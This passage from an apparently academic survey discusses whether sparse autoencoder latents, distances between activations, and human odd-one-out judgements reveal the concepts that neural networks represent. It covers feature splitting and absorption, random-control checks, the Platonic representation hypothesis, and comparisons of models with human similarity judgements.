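Larger SAEs may combine features because doing so reduces the sparsity penalty. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with objects that come in three colours and three shapes. A dictionary can represent them with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square".

Suppose "blue" and "square" have directions of length 1 at right angles, and a blue square produces the activation blue + square. The dictionary of six reconstructs this activation with two latents, each with a value of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. The dictionary of nine has a latent for "blue square", with the direction 0.71 × blue + 0.71 × square. This latent alone reconstructs the activation with a value of 1.41, so the penalty is 1.41λ. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the dictionary of nine, even if the network computes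 colour and shape separately.

As dictionaries grow, several narrower latents often replace a general one. Researchers call this feature splitting. Leask and colleagues cite a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into latents for letters, digits and encoded text. Splitting might be harmless for a pluralist about concepts, since people also have both general and specific concepts.

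Feature absorption, a related effect described by Chanin and colleagues, is more of a problem for labelling. An SAE might have a general latent for words that start with "L" and a narrower one for "lion". Using one latent that combines both directions on the word "lion" lowers the sparsity penalty, as it does for "blue square". The general latent then doesn't activate on "lion", even though the word starts with "L". This could explain why the latent for "s" that Zhang and colleagues studied didn't activate on many words beginning with "st", on which another latent was active.

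Because of absorption, a "dog" latent can fail to activate on "greyhound" even when the network represents a greyhound as a dog. The "dog" direction may still be present in the activation, as part of the direction of a "greyhound" latent. Before concluding that the network has made a mistake, researchers should check whether a probe for "dog" also fails on that word, and whether other active latents share the "dog" direction.

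### When a random control scores as well

Good labels for an SAE's latents are evidence that the SAE found the network's features only if the labels would be worse had it not found them. Researchers have tested this with two kinds of control, one that randomizes the network and one that randomizes part of the SAE.

Heap and colleagues reported in 2025 that SAEs can produce latents with plausible labels even when the language model has random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same with an untrained GPT-2, where automatic labels could still score highly. This may be because a random network still gives different words different activations, so an SAE can find latents that respond to particular words. A latent that responds to the word "dog" could then be labelled "dog" even if the network had learned nothing about dogs.

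Retraining the SAEs distinguished the two networks much better than the labels did. SAEs trained on the untrained GPT-2 had few stable latents, whereas those trained on the normal GPT-2 had many. But stability isn't enough to show that a latent is a feature, because every SAE might have the same bias. If the sparsity penalty favours a single "blue square" latent over separate latents for colour and shape, it could do so with every seed.

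Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and restricted the SAE instead. Using Gemma-2-2B, they compared normal SAEs with three kinds of control:

- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions stay at their random starting values, but training can still adjust when each latent is active.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions can move, but each must keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting value.
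- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that determine what activates each latent stay random, while training adjusts the thresholds and the directions.

A language model tested each label by using it to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did, so guessing would score 0.5. For one common type of SAE, the labels scored 0.90 with normal training and 0.88 with the soft-frozen version. The soft-frozen version did as well as the normal one on RAVEL, which tests whether researchers can change a city's country without changing its other properties.

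The soft-frozen directions are much less random than the term suggests. In two dimensions, a direction that starts at (1, 0) can move to (0.8, 0.6), which raises its similarity to (0, 1) from 0 to 0.6. In a layer the size of Gemma's, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these latents had considerable room to learn. The stricter controls did worse. With the decoder completely frozen, the RAVEL score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with about 0.72 to 0.74 for the normal SAE.

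The frozen encoder is the most relevant control for labels, because a label describes what activates a latent. Only about 30 per cent of its latents scored above 0.7, so training the encoder makes a large difference to the labels. But a score of 0.75 for one latent would still be weak evidence that it is a feature of the network.

Suppose 90 per cent of latents that match a feature of the network have good labels, but so do 80 per cent of those that don't. If half of all latents match a feature, finding a good label for a latent raises the probability that it matches one from 50 to only 53 per cent. The label can therefore accurately describe when the latent is active but provide little evidence that the network has a corresponding state of its own.

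Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the right number of latents. When some directions were active much more often than others, all four types of SAE captured 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. But three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Almost all of the recovered directions were among the most frequently active.

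### The strong feature hypothesis

Many researchers hope to list all of a model's features and use the list to check how the model will behave. This plan depends on the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks encode everything as directions. It usually also depends on each direction having one simple meaning that people can understand in isolation. Together, these assumptions make up the strong feature hypothesis. If it were true, a long enough list of labelled directions would completely describe a network's computation.

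Successful experiments with particular directions support only the weak form. For example, the swap from Texas to California doesn't show that all of Claude 3.5 Haiku's information about states works the same way.

The idea of a simple meaning is also unclear. "Dog" and "greyhound" might both be simple concepts, or "dog" might be a combination of all the breeds. The coloured shapes raise the same question for directions. Adding more latents doesn't resolve it, since a large enough dictionary could have a separate latent for every activation in its training data and reconstruct them all perfectly without identifying anything they have in common.

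Some directions may also have a clear role but no meaning visible in the input. For example, a computer program that repeats a step five times has to count the repetitions. If a network had a direction for such a count, the passages that activate it might have no subject in common, and researchers would have to understand the whole procedure to interpret the direction. The latents that Hoang and colleagues found to be involved in copying words may be an example.

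### Knowledge without a feature

A more basic objection is that a network may have knowledge without having any state that represents it. Daniel Dennett's *Styles of Mental Representation* distinguishes explicit from tacit representation. An explicit representation is a separate state that stands for something, like an entry in a spreadsheet. Tacit representation consists of complex dispositions to behave in the right way, which don't break down into explicit rules or facts.

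Dennett argued that some knowledge has to be tacit. A chess player might recall the rule for moving a knight and then apply it. If applying a rule always required recalling another rule, the player could never move. At some point, the player's brain must simply work in a way that produces legal moves.

AlphaZero, a chess program that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves, might choose one move over another because a search of thousands of positions favoured it. The program has a state that represents the chosen move, but it may have no single state that represents why that move is better.

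A network might likewise handle dogs correctly in every context without having a "dog" feature. By Williams and colleagues' definition, it would have no representation of dogs. But it might still satisfy Evans's generality constraint, which concerns the thoughts someone can have, not how the brain stores them. Failing to find a feature for a concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

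This argument shows that tacit knowledge is possible, but it doesn't show how common it is in language models. Experiments can provide evidence against tacit knowledge in particular cases. If Claude 3.5 Haiku's knowledge of Texas were entirely tacit, there would be no reason to expect the swap with California to work.

### Realism, instrumentalism and pluralism

Realists about features hold that a network has a particular set of features, whether or not an SAE finds them. On this view, differences between SAEs are a measurement problem. The artificial data support this explanation, since SAEs missed directions that researchers knew were there, or gave different results for them. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences in real models to the loss, which has many local minima, meaning solutions that no small change to the SAE's weights would improve. Two SAEs can therefore learn different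 dictionaries even if one set of features is correct.

But realists also need some way to identify the correct set. If they can explain away every disagreement as a failure of the method, no result from an SAE could count against their view.

Instrumentalists treat features as useful ways to describe activations. Paulo and Belrose lean towards this view when they call the output of an SAE a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the model uses. An instrumentalist can keep two incompatible dictionaries if one is better for detecting spam and the other for steering. This position resembles Egan's view that content is a gloss, and it has a similar problem. If "dog" is just a convenient label for part of a description, it is hard to say why a "dog" feature activating on a fox would be the network's mistake and not the researcher's.

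Pluralists hold that several decompositions can each describe something real. A biologist can correctly classify the same animal as both a dog and a greyhound. Leask and colleagues don't explicitly defend this position, but it fits their advice to try SAEs of several sizes and choose the one that suits the task.

Good reconstruction alone is too weak a test for a pluralist to use, because the controls with random components also reconstruct activations to some extent. A stricter test is whether a decomposition matches how the network uses the activations. Suppose that replacing the direction for "blue" with the one for "red" changes the color the network reports for squares, circles and triangles, but not the shape. The dictionary of six can describe this as one change, while the dictionary of nine needs three. If later layers also respond to blue squares in a way that can't be predicted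 from their responses to other blue things and other squares, then the network uses the combination too, and a pluralist could accept both dictionaries.

### Attempts to restore uniqueness

One practical response is to build a new SAE from only the latents most likely to reappear when an SAE is retrained. Gerasimov and colleagues did this after pooling latents from several SAEs and removing near-duplicates. After brief further training, the new SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as a normal one. This method produces a more repeatable dictionary, but it doesn't show that the network has only one set of features.

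Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it could. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K directions from a dictionary of M, and that sparse combinations of these directions are easy to tell apart. They also assume that every combination of K features occurs, with widely varying strengths. They then prove three things about any other dictionary of this kind that gives the same activations exactly:

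1. It can't manage with fewer than K active directions per input.
2. If it has the same M and K, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
3. If it has fewer than M directions, it needs at least 2K of them for some input.

With 10,000 features and at most 30 active at once, for example, a dictionary of 9,999 directions would sometimes have to use 60.

The coloured shapes don't meet these conditions. No object is both red and blue all over, and every feature in the example has the same strength. The dictionary of nine can therefore describe each object with one direction where the original needs two. By the theorem, a network's features are unique if they combine freely enough, but many features in real text may not combine that freely. For one such case, where a general feature is always active when a more specific one is, Peng and colleagues prove the weaker result that the inputs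 that activate each feature stay the same even though the directions may vary.

They also explain why SAEs disagree. Under their assumptions, a small SAE with a suitable limit on active latents finds the most common features, and larger SAEs find those and some rarer ones. Many latents should therefore persist as the SAE grows. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 per cent of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in each of five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 latents. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. With principal component analysis, an older method, the shared portion never exceeded 15 per cent.

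The theory also predicts that general latents lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is large enough. Suppose an SAE has only one latent to cover "pet", "dog" and "cat". It will learn a mixture that is active for all pets. With two latents, it will learn "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent is active for every pet. With three, it can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately.

Peng and colleagues found this pattern with words beginning with "a". In an SAE with 512 latents, the best latent for "a" was active on 96 per cent of the test words beginning with "ab". With 2,048 latents the share fell to 24 per cent, and with 131,072 it rose again to 95 per cent. The dip disappeared when they let the smaller SAEs use more latents at once, which suggests that limiting active latents too strictly causes much of the splitting.

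These results weaken the case that SAEs necessarily break features into ever smaller pieces, although about 30 per cent of the directions in the smaller SAEs did not persist. The theorem also assumes that a sparse dictionary exists, which is part of what critics of the strong feature hypothesis dispute. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could be a reason to doubt the assumption. They tested only embedding models, and propose testing the internal layers of language models next.

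Even if every SAE found the same dictionary of features, this would show only which directions a network uses to represent things, not what they represent. If every SAE found a direction that responds to dogs and some foxes, the disjunction problem would remain: the direction could represent dogs and respond to some foxes by mistake, or it could represent a category that includes both.

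## Evidence from the relations between features

The disjunction problem might be easier to solve if a state's content depended on its relations to the network's other states as well as on what activates it. Suppose a state responds to dogs and a few foxes. There would be more reason to think it represents dogs if it lay close to the network's states for kennels and leashes, and far from those for dens and hen houses. In theories based on resemblance or conceptual role, such relations help determine content, and researchers can measure some of them as distances between activations.

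### The same distances from different coordinates

Suppose three networks each have a layer with two units and process the same pictures of a dog, a wolf and a car. The second network's activations are the same as the first's, but rotated by 90 degrees. The third network's activations are the same as the first's, except that the value of the first unit is multiplied by 10.

| | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
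|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (20, 1) |
| Wolf | (3, 1) | (−1, 3) | (30, 1) |
| Car | (2, 5) | (−5, 2) | (20, 5) |
| Distance from dog to wolf | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Distance from dog to car | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Distance from wolf to car | 4.12 | 4.12 | 10.77 |

Every distance is the same in the original and rotated networks, even though all six coordinates differ. Comparing the networks unit by unit would miss this similarity. Distances can also be compared between networks with different numbers of units.

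The philosopher Paul Churchland based a theory called state-space semantics on such relations. In this theory, a state's content depends on its position relative to other states, so two brains could share a concept even if their neurons had nothing in common. Like other forms of holism, the theory faces the objection that people whose states are related even slightly differently would not share meanings. Holists can reply that these people still understand each other because their meanings are similar.

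In *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, Grindrod (2026) summarises Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore's objection that holists have no sound account of this similarity. Distance measures similarity clearly within one space, but two spaces can give different results. In the original network the dog is closest to the wolf, while in the stretched one it is closest to the car. Holists need a reason to prefer one space, and a way to compare a point in one with a point in the other.

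Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell replied in 2000 by comparing the distances between activations in each network instead of the activations' coordinates. This approach works for the rotated network, whose distances match the original's exactly. For the stretched network, it measures how much the distances differ but doesn't show which network has the right similarities. Researchers also have to know which points correspond. They usually know this from having given both networks the same inputs, rather than from the geometry.

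### Grindrod's defence of holism

Grindrod asks what picture of meaning language models suggest, without claiming that it is true of human language. Word2vec, an early model, learned to predict a missing word from the words around it. Training gave each word a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts got similar lists. Since the model learned only from text, it seemed to capture a word's meaning through that word's relations to other words. Grindrod thinks the same reasoning applies to newer models, although they compute a different activation for a word each time it occurs.

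Grindrod, Porter and Hansen answered Fodor and Lepore by looking at how researchers compare spaces in practice. Researchers treat a word as having the same meaning in two spaces to the extent that it has the same nearest neighbours in both. On this view, the word's meaning lies in a network of words joined by stronger or weaker similarities, and spaces with different coordinates can represent the same network equally well.

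SAEs suggest instead that meanings consist of parts. The activation for "king" might combine latents for masculine, royal and leader. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the model might remove "ferocious" from the activation at "lion" and add "cuddly". Jerrold Katz and Fodor defended a similar theory of word meaning in 1963, though Fodor later rejected it. If the theory is right, words lie close together because they share parts, and we don't need their relations to each other to explain their meanings.

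Grindrod argues that an SAE's latents need not be parts of meaning, even though the SAE rebuilds every activation by adding them up. Suppose someone prints every English word on its own sheet of paper and cuts each sheet into ten columns. Many of the columns will be interchangeable between words, but they are parts of the printed words, not of what the words mean.

Grindrod also argues that actual latents make poor building blocks. In an SAE for a very small model, four latents were noticeably active on the word "growing" in the opening of *Moby-Dick*. They responded to forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that make "me" or "myself" likely to follow, and verbs involving the body. The latent for "grow" supplies nearly all of the meaning, so the word's meaning has barely been broken down into parts. Grindrod chose this example because so few latents were active, which should have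 favoured the theory.

A random sample of latents from Gemma-2-2B included ones for salt, air conditioning and aviation regulations, which are too specific to be components of most other meanings. The largest SAEs also have more latents than the language has words. Matryoshka SAEs, whose training encourages some latents to be more general than others, didn't clearly provide better components. Grindrod therefore treats latents as members of the network of similarities, alongside words.

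He argues that this requires the features to be countable. Latents are directions in a continuous space, so there is always another direction between any two, and it is hard to see how infinitely many features could form a network. He answers that most of the directions in between mean nothing, so we should not expect, for example, a meaningful feature halfway between "salt" and "air conditioning systems".

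Grindrod compares spaces by their nearest neighbours, so he needs gaps between features, which countability doesn't guarantee. Fractions are countable, but there is another fraction between any two, so no fraction has a nearest neighbour. Grindrod comes close to requiring gaps when he suggests that the space is at least partly discrete, with possible exceptions such as "tall". But there are many such exceptions, including temperatures, colours and dates, which all have meaningful values in between. A state halfway between those for 20 and 30 degrees could represent 25 degrees. Holists could handle these exceptions by comparing neighbours within a finite sample of inputs, but the result would then depend on the sample.

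Grindrod's case against treating latents as parts of meanings is also stronger than his case for holism. Latents that make poor building blocks might still be atoms in Fodor's sense, each with a meaning that doesn't depend on the others. Grindrod himself says that the way researchers build and label a dictionary of latents suggests atomism. And if the latents for "dog" and "wolf" lie close together, that might be because they already represent similar animals, not because closeness gives them their meanings.

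### Days on a ring

Contents with meaningful intermediate values are a problem for SAEs as well as for Grindrod. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 sentences that differed mainly in one respect, such as the day, temperature or colour mentioned. They plotted the layer 19 activations along the few directions in which the activations varied most. The days of the week formed a ring, as Engels and colleagues had found earlier. Colours formed a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it.

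Quantities that don't repeat can lie along an open curve. In 2025, Gurnee and colleagues studied one example, the count that a language model keeps to decide where to break a line of text. Researchers call such curved shapes manifolds, though Bhalla and colleagues caution that real activations may not fit the strict mathematical definition.

To test whether the model uses the shapes, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations between values, such as from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday. The model's predictions changed smoothly, which is evidence that the positions affect later layers. But blending two unrelated directions could also change the predictions smoothly. The evidence would be more convincing if moving from Wednesday to Friday around the ring made the model predict "Thursday" on the way.

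Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1. The reading along Wednesday's direction is then 1 for Wednesday, 0.62 for Tuesday and Thursday, and negative for the other days. A latent that subtracts 0.7 from this reading before applying the rectifier is active only for Wednesday. Seven such latents could cover the week, and each day label would be accurate, but none of the latents would represent the order of the days. Strengthening the "Wednesday" latent would also push the activation outwards, off the circle, instead of around it towards Thursday.

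Bhalla and colleagues call this arrangement shattering and distinguish it from capture, in which a small, fixed group of latents describes every point on the shape. In capture, the same latents are active for every day on the ring, and their values together give the day's position. Dilution is the intermediate case, in which many latents with overlapping ranges cover the shape and no small group is enough to describe it.

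Bhalla and colleagues first trained SAEs on artificial activations built from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs came closest to capture when they used about four latents per input, and did worse with fewer or more. The researchers also trained five types of SAE in several sizes on Llama's activations and analysed those that reconstructed the activations well. On average, these SAEs needed far more latents to describe a shape than the shape had dimensions. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that the SAEs dilute the shapes, preserving them but dividing them among many partly redundant latents.

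### What happens to "one latent, one concept"

A familiar concept, such as a particular year, can be spread over several latents. Most of the SAEs had some latents that depended on a year's last digit and others that carried information about the decade. A latent for years ending in 7 and one for the 1980s could together pick out 1987, though neither is specific to that year. People can understand the category "years ending in 7" but do not often use it.

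A single latent could still correspond to the human concept of Wednesday. The concept of a day of the week would correspond to the whole group of latents, because it includes the order of the days. With dilution, even the concept of Wednesday may have no latent of its own. A latent might be strongly active for Wednesday, weakly active for Thursday and also active for something unrelated, so "Wednesday" would describe only part of its behaviour.

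Bhalla and colleagues suggest that curved shapes could help explain why SAEs trained with different seeds differ and why steering, which moves activations off the shape, fails in some cases. This is plausible, but finding some rings and curves doesn't show how many of these cases they explain.

If groups of latents represent some concepts, researchers need a way to find the groups. Comparing the latents' directions can miss a group, because latents for different parts of a ring can point in quite different directions. Bhalla and colleagues compared five methods on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. Two methods based on which latents were active together separated the groups most clearly. One of these also takes into account which latents exclude each other, as separate latents for Wednesday and Thursday would. When they applied this method to a whole SAE, they found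 known groups, such as temperature, and a new one concerning uncertainty in scientific measurements. They regard such grouping as a workaround because many latents respond to several things.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

If different networks arranged the same inputs in the same way, the arrangement would be less likely to be an accident of one network's training. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from images and others from text. Among 78 vision models, they found that those that performed better across a range of tasks were also more alike. To compare vision models with language models, they used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions:

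1. Run 1,024 pictures through a vision model and their captions through a language model.
2. For each picture, find the ten pictures with the most similar activations.
3. For its caption, find the ten captions with the most similar activations.
4. Calculate the share of neighbours that match, and average this over all the pairs.

If a picture and its caption share two of their ten neighbours, that pair scores 0.2. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on average. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more closely with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 was noise or a real difference.

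Their theoretical argument concerns an idealised world in which every event has exactly one picture and one description. They consider networks that learn to tell which observations tend to occur together. Apart from a constant, such a network gives observations a and b the similarity

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability of observing both together. Suppose rain and umbrellas each have a probability of 0.2, and a probability of 0.1 of occurring together. K is then log(0.1 / 0.04), or about 0.92. The probabilities are the same whether the network sees pictures or reads descriptions, so both kinds of network learn the same similarities. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) presents a related theorem. If two media depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it, separately trained networks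 reach the same solution up to a rotation.

Real pictures and captions don't correspond this neatly. One picture can have many descriptions, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that no picture could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". The theorems explain why networks might converge, but researchers still have to measure how much they do.

### How much of the agreement is real

Some measures find similarity between networks that have nothing in common. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two causes. Measures that use all the distances at once tend to give higher scores to layers with more units, even for random activations. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, and deeper networks have more pairs to choose from.

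They corrected for both by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and recalculating the score 200 times in their controlled experiments. Let τ be a score that the shuffled data exceed only 5 per cent of the time. If s is the real score and 1 is the maximum, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if s is below τ. With s = 0.5 and τ = 0.4, for example, only 0.17 remains.

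The correction reduced the correlation between centred kernel alignment (CKA), a widely used measure of overall similarity, and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them. That would support Grindrod's way of comparing spaces more than a method based on exact distances.

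Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, question how much even the shared neighbours show. With only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a car may be other vehicles because nothing closer is available. With millions, the nearest neighbours might be cars in the same pose in a vision model, but captions about the same make of car in a language model. When they increased the number of items to 15 million, agreement between vision and language models on the ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections.

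Agreement between vision and language models stayed stable when the comparison instead used the nearest 1 per cent of items. The models therefore share broad categories but organise the items within them differently. More detailed captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing information in the captions doesn't explain the whole difference.

*From Plato to Aristotle* argues that these studies reach different conclusions partly because their tests differ in strength. Comparing ten neighbours among 15 million items tests much finer distinctions than comparing ten among 1,024, so some of the fall is expected. This fits Koepke and colleagues' finding that only the broad structure is shared. The paper also re-examines the trend in overall similarity that Gröger and colleagues removed. Part of that trend may have disappeared because they corrected the best score over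 all layers. At fixed layers, the trend kept its direction after correction.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proposes that networks share relations between inputs without sharing exact distances. One of its tests joins all the inputs into a single tree using the shortest possible links. Such a tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. *From Plato to Aristotle* found that these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the links that vision and language models shared, so the test mostly repeats the comparison of nearest neighbours.

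Researchers also disagree about whether language models keep becoming more like vision models as they improve. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer followed this trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, blame the short, noisy Wikipedia captions used to compare the models. Across 21 language models, the correlation between scores on a general knowledge test and agreement with a vision model was 0.46 with those captions and 0.66 with detailed captions written by people. It was still 0.59 when the detailed captions were cut to a tenth of their length, so the quality of the captions seems to matter more than their length.

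Herbst and colleagues found no significant correlation with mathematical ability, which suggests that any convergence reflects world knowledge more than general ability. With good captions, agreement between vision and language models rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for models of the same kind. But these tests used ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so they don't answer Koepke and colleagues' point about finer distinctions.

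Some similarity may come from the networks' design rather than from what they learned. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that language models with random weights had a CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. But Gröger and colleagues found that CKA, among other measures, is unreliable without correction. The result also doesn't show that the shared neighbours of vision and language models come from their design.

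### From shared structure to shared concepts

Agreement on broad categories is evidence that a distinction such as dogs versus cars doesn't depend on one network or one medium. It is much weaker evidence for narrower labels. Two networks could both group dogs together while one arranged them by pose and the other by breed. A latent for a small part of one arrangement might then have no counterpart in the other. The measurements also compare whole activations, so they don't identify which direction or latent represents dogs in either network.

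Distances alone also don't show that a network uses its representations, or solve the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren suggest that a stronger version of the Platonic hypothesis would require examining what the networks do with their representations in particular tasks.

Even complete convergence could have several explanations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming but reports no consensus on what networks converge to. Huh and colleagues propose that they converge to a representation of reality, but also note that developers often try to build systems that reason and perform like people. People also chose what to photograph and wrote the captions in the training data. Networks could therefore agree because they learned how people divide up the world, even if other ways of dividing it would work equally well.

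## Evidence from comparing networks with people

Even when networks categorize things in similar ways, they may categorize them differently from people. Researchers usually test this by giving people and networks the same questions about which objects are alike.

### The odd-one-out task

In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. Given a dog, a wolf and a sofa, most people would probably pick the sofa, but someone thinking about what belongs in a house might pick the wolf. Two objects count as similar if participants usually keep them together, whatever the third object is.

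Several recent studies use the human choices published in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, which cover 1,854 objects. These objects can form about 1.06 billion sets of three, so the researchers sampled 0.44 per cent of them, collecting 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people online.

To explain the choices, researchers look for a small number of properties, called dimensions, and give each object a weight on each one. The similarity of objects i and j is

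s(i, j) = x₁(i)x₁(j) + x₂(i)x₂(j) + …

where each x is a weight. The probability that someone keeps i and j together, and so picks k, is

P(k) = exp(s(i, j)) / [exp(s(i, j)) + exp(s(i, k)) + exp(s(j, k))]

Suppose one dimension concerns animals and another homes, and the weights are (1, 1) for the dog, (2, 0) for the wolf and (0, 1) for the sofa. The similarity is 2 for dog and wolf, 1 for dog and sofa, and 0 for wolf and sofa. The formula predicts that people will pick the sofa 67 per cent of the time, the wolf 24 per cent and the dog 9 per cent.

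The weights start at random values, and training adjusts them to make the observed choices as probable as possible. No weight can be negative, and a penalty keeps most of them near 0, much as in a sparse autoencoder. Researchers then name each dimension after the objects with the highest weights. These names rest on a few extreme examples, a weakness they share with labels for latents.

People disagree about many of the triplets, so no method can predict every choice. The best achievable accuracy, called the noise ceiling, is about 67 per cent for the human choices, while guessing gives 33 per cent.

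The question is also vague about which properties to judge by. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups were told to judge 190 objects by how they look, what they are for, or where people find them. Without such instructions, people and networks could have the same concepts and still choose differently because they prioritize different properties.

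### A vision network's "animal" dimension

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, applied this method to VGG-16, an older image classifier often used in vision research. The network can't answer questions, so they derived its choices from its activations. They ran 24,102 photographs of the 1,854 objects through it and recorded the activations in the layer just before the output. For each of 20 million sets of three photographs, they found the two with the most similar activations and counted the third as the odd one out.

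The network's choices produced 70 dimensions and the human choices 68. A weighted sum of the layer's units predicted each of the network's dimensions well, so the dimensions roughly correspond to directions in the layer. Many had natural names, such as "food", "round" and "green". But two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged most of the human ones to be about meaning, and more of the network's to be about appearance or a mixture of appearance and meaning. Four other networks showed the same bias toward appearance, though it was smaller in CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions.

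Overall, the human and network similarities had a correlation of 0.55. The best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80, but even these could cover different things. The network's "animal" dimension was weak on some pictures of animals and strong on pictures of cages and mesh, while the human one was consistently strong on animals.

The usual checks had not revealed this. Mahner and colleagues had generated images that maximised each dimension, highlighted the parts of photographs that affected it, and changed colours, shapes and backgrounds to see how it responded. The results largely supported the dimensions' labels. The researchers noticed the cages only when they compared the network with people and looked at pictures on which the human and network "animal" dimensions disagreed. This is a strong reason to include such comparisons when judging a label.

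The network also often made the same choices as people but based them on different dimensions. It might group two objects by shape, for example, while people group them by use. Matching choices are therefore weak evidence of matching concepts unless researchers also compare the dimensions used to make them.

### Models that can answer the question

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models, both now several generations old, the same 4.7 million questions. GPT-3.5 received the objects' names with short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received pictures. The researchers derived 66 dimensions for each model and compared them with 66 derived from the human choices.

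| | People | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices that the dimensions predicted | 64.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% |
| Noise ceiling | 67.2% | 65.1% | 73.8% |
| Dimensions that matched a human one | – | 31 of 66 | 42 of 66 |
| Dimensions needed per object | 7 to 13 | 3 to 8 | 2 to 10 |

The bottom row gives the number of dimensions that are enough to retain 95 to 99 per cent of the accuracy.

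Du and colleagues counted two dimensions as matching if their correlation was above 0.4. With 1,854 objects, a correlation that high is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but one dimension may explain as little as 16 per cent of the variation in the other. A model's "animal" dimension and the human one could meet this standard while differing on many animals.

Dimensions for animals, food, technology and transport appeared in people and both models. People also had dimensions for white, red, black and several shapes, most of which the models lacked. The models had some narrower categories that people didn't, such as vegetables, headwear and livestock. In Gemini, the human dimensions for animals and for disgusting things merged into one for insects. The lack of a vegetable dimension in people means only that they didn't rely on the concept much when choosing between objects from such a varied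 collection, not that they don't have it.

GPT-3.5 may lack colour dimensions partly because it was given general descriptions, which might not mention an object's colour, while people saw a particular object. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini was given pictures and still had no dimension for red or black. Models that accept pictures do share some of people's judgements about materials. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, GPT-4o, a later model, agreed with people on 47 per cent of choices, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It is hard to say how good that score is without knowing how often people agree with each other about materials.

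These dimensions summarise the models' answers, and the researchers had no access to the inside of either model. A short list of mostly familiar properties can predict what the models choose, but this doesn't show that GPT-3.5 has a direction or a latent for "livestock". The study is therefore evidence about human-like behaviour more than about features.

### Concepts from descriptions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined activations in Llama 3 70B, an open model trained only to predict text. They gave it a reverse dictionary task, in which the model must supply the word that fits a description, such as "moon" for "Earth's natural satellite". Each prompt began with example descriptions and their words. The model gave exactly the right word 80 per cent of the time with one example and 89 per cent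 with 24.

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues included in the prompt the same description the model had to name, paired with a wrong label such as a random string of letters. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the right word instead. The added examples changed how the model used the description, so it was not just looking the description up in the prompt.

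The researchers took the model's activation after each description as its representation of the concept and measured the similarities between concepts. These similarities became stable as the number of examples grew. Their correlation with the similarities from 120 examples was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. The choice of examples therefore made little difference once there were enough of them.

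The representations then had to predict how people use the concepts:

- **Odd-one-out choices.** They predicted 52.4 per cent of the human choices in THINGS, compared with 43.5 per cent for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. The noise ceiling was 67.7 per cent.
- **Categories.** They placed over 90 per cent of objects in the right category, such as food or clothing.
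- **Ratings.** They predicted human ratings such as how fast or how large various animals are. Across 52 combinations of category and property, the median correlation was 0.82.

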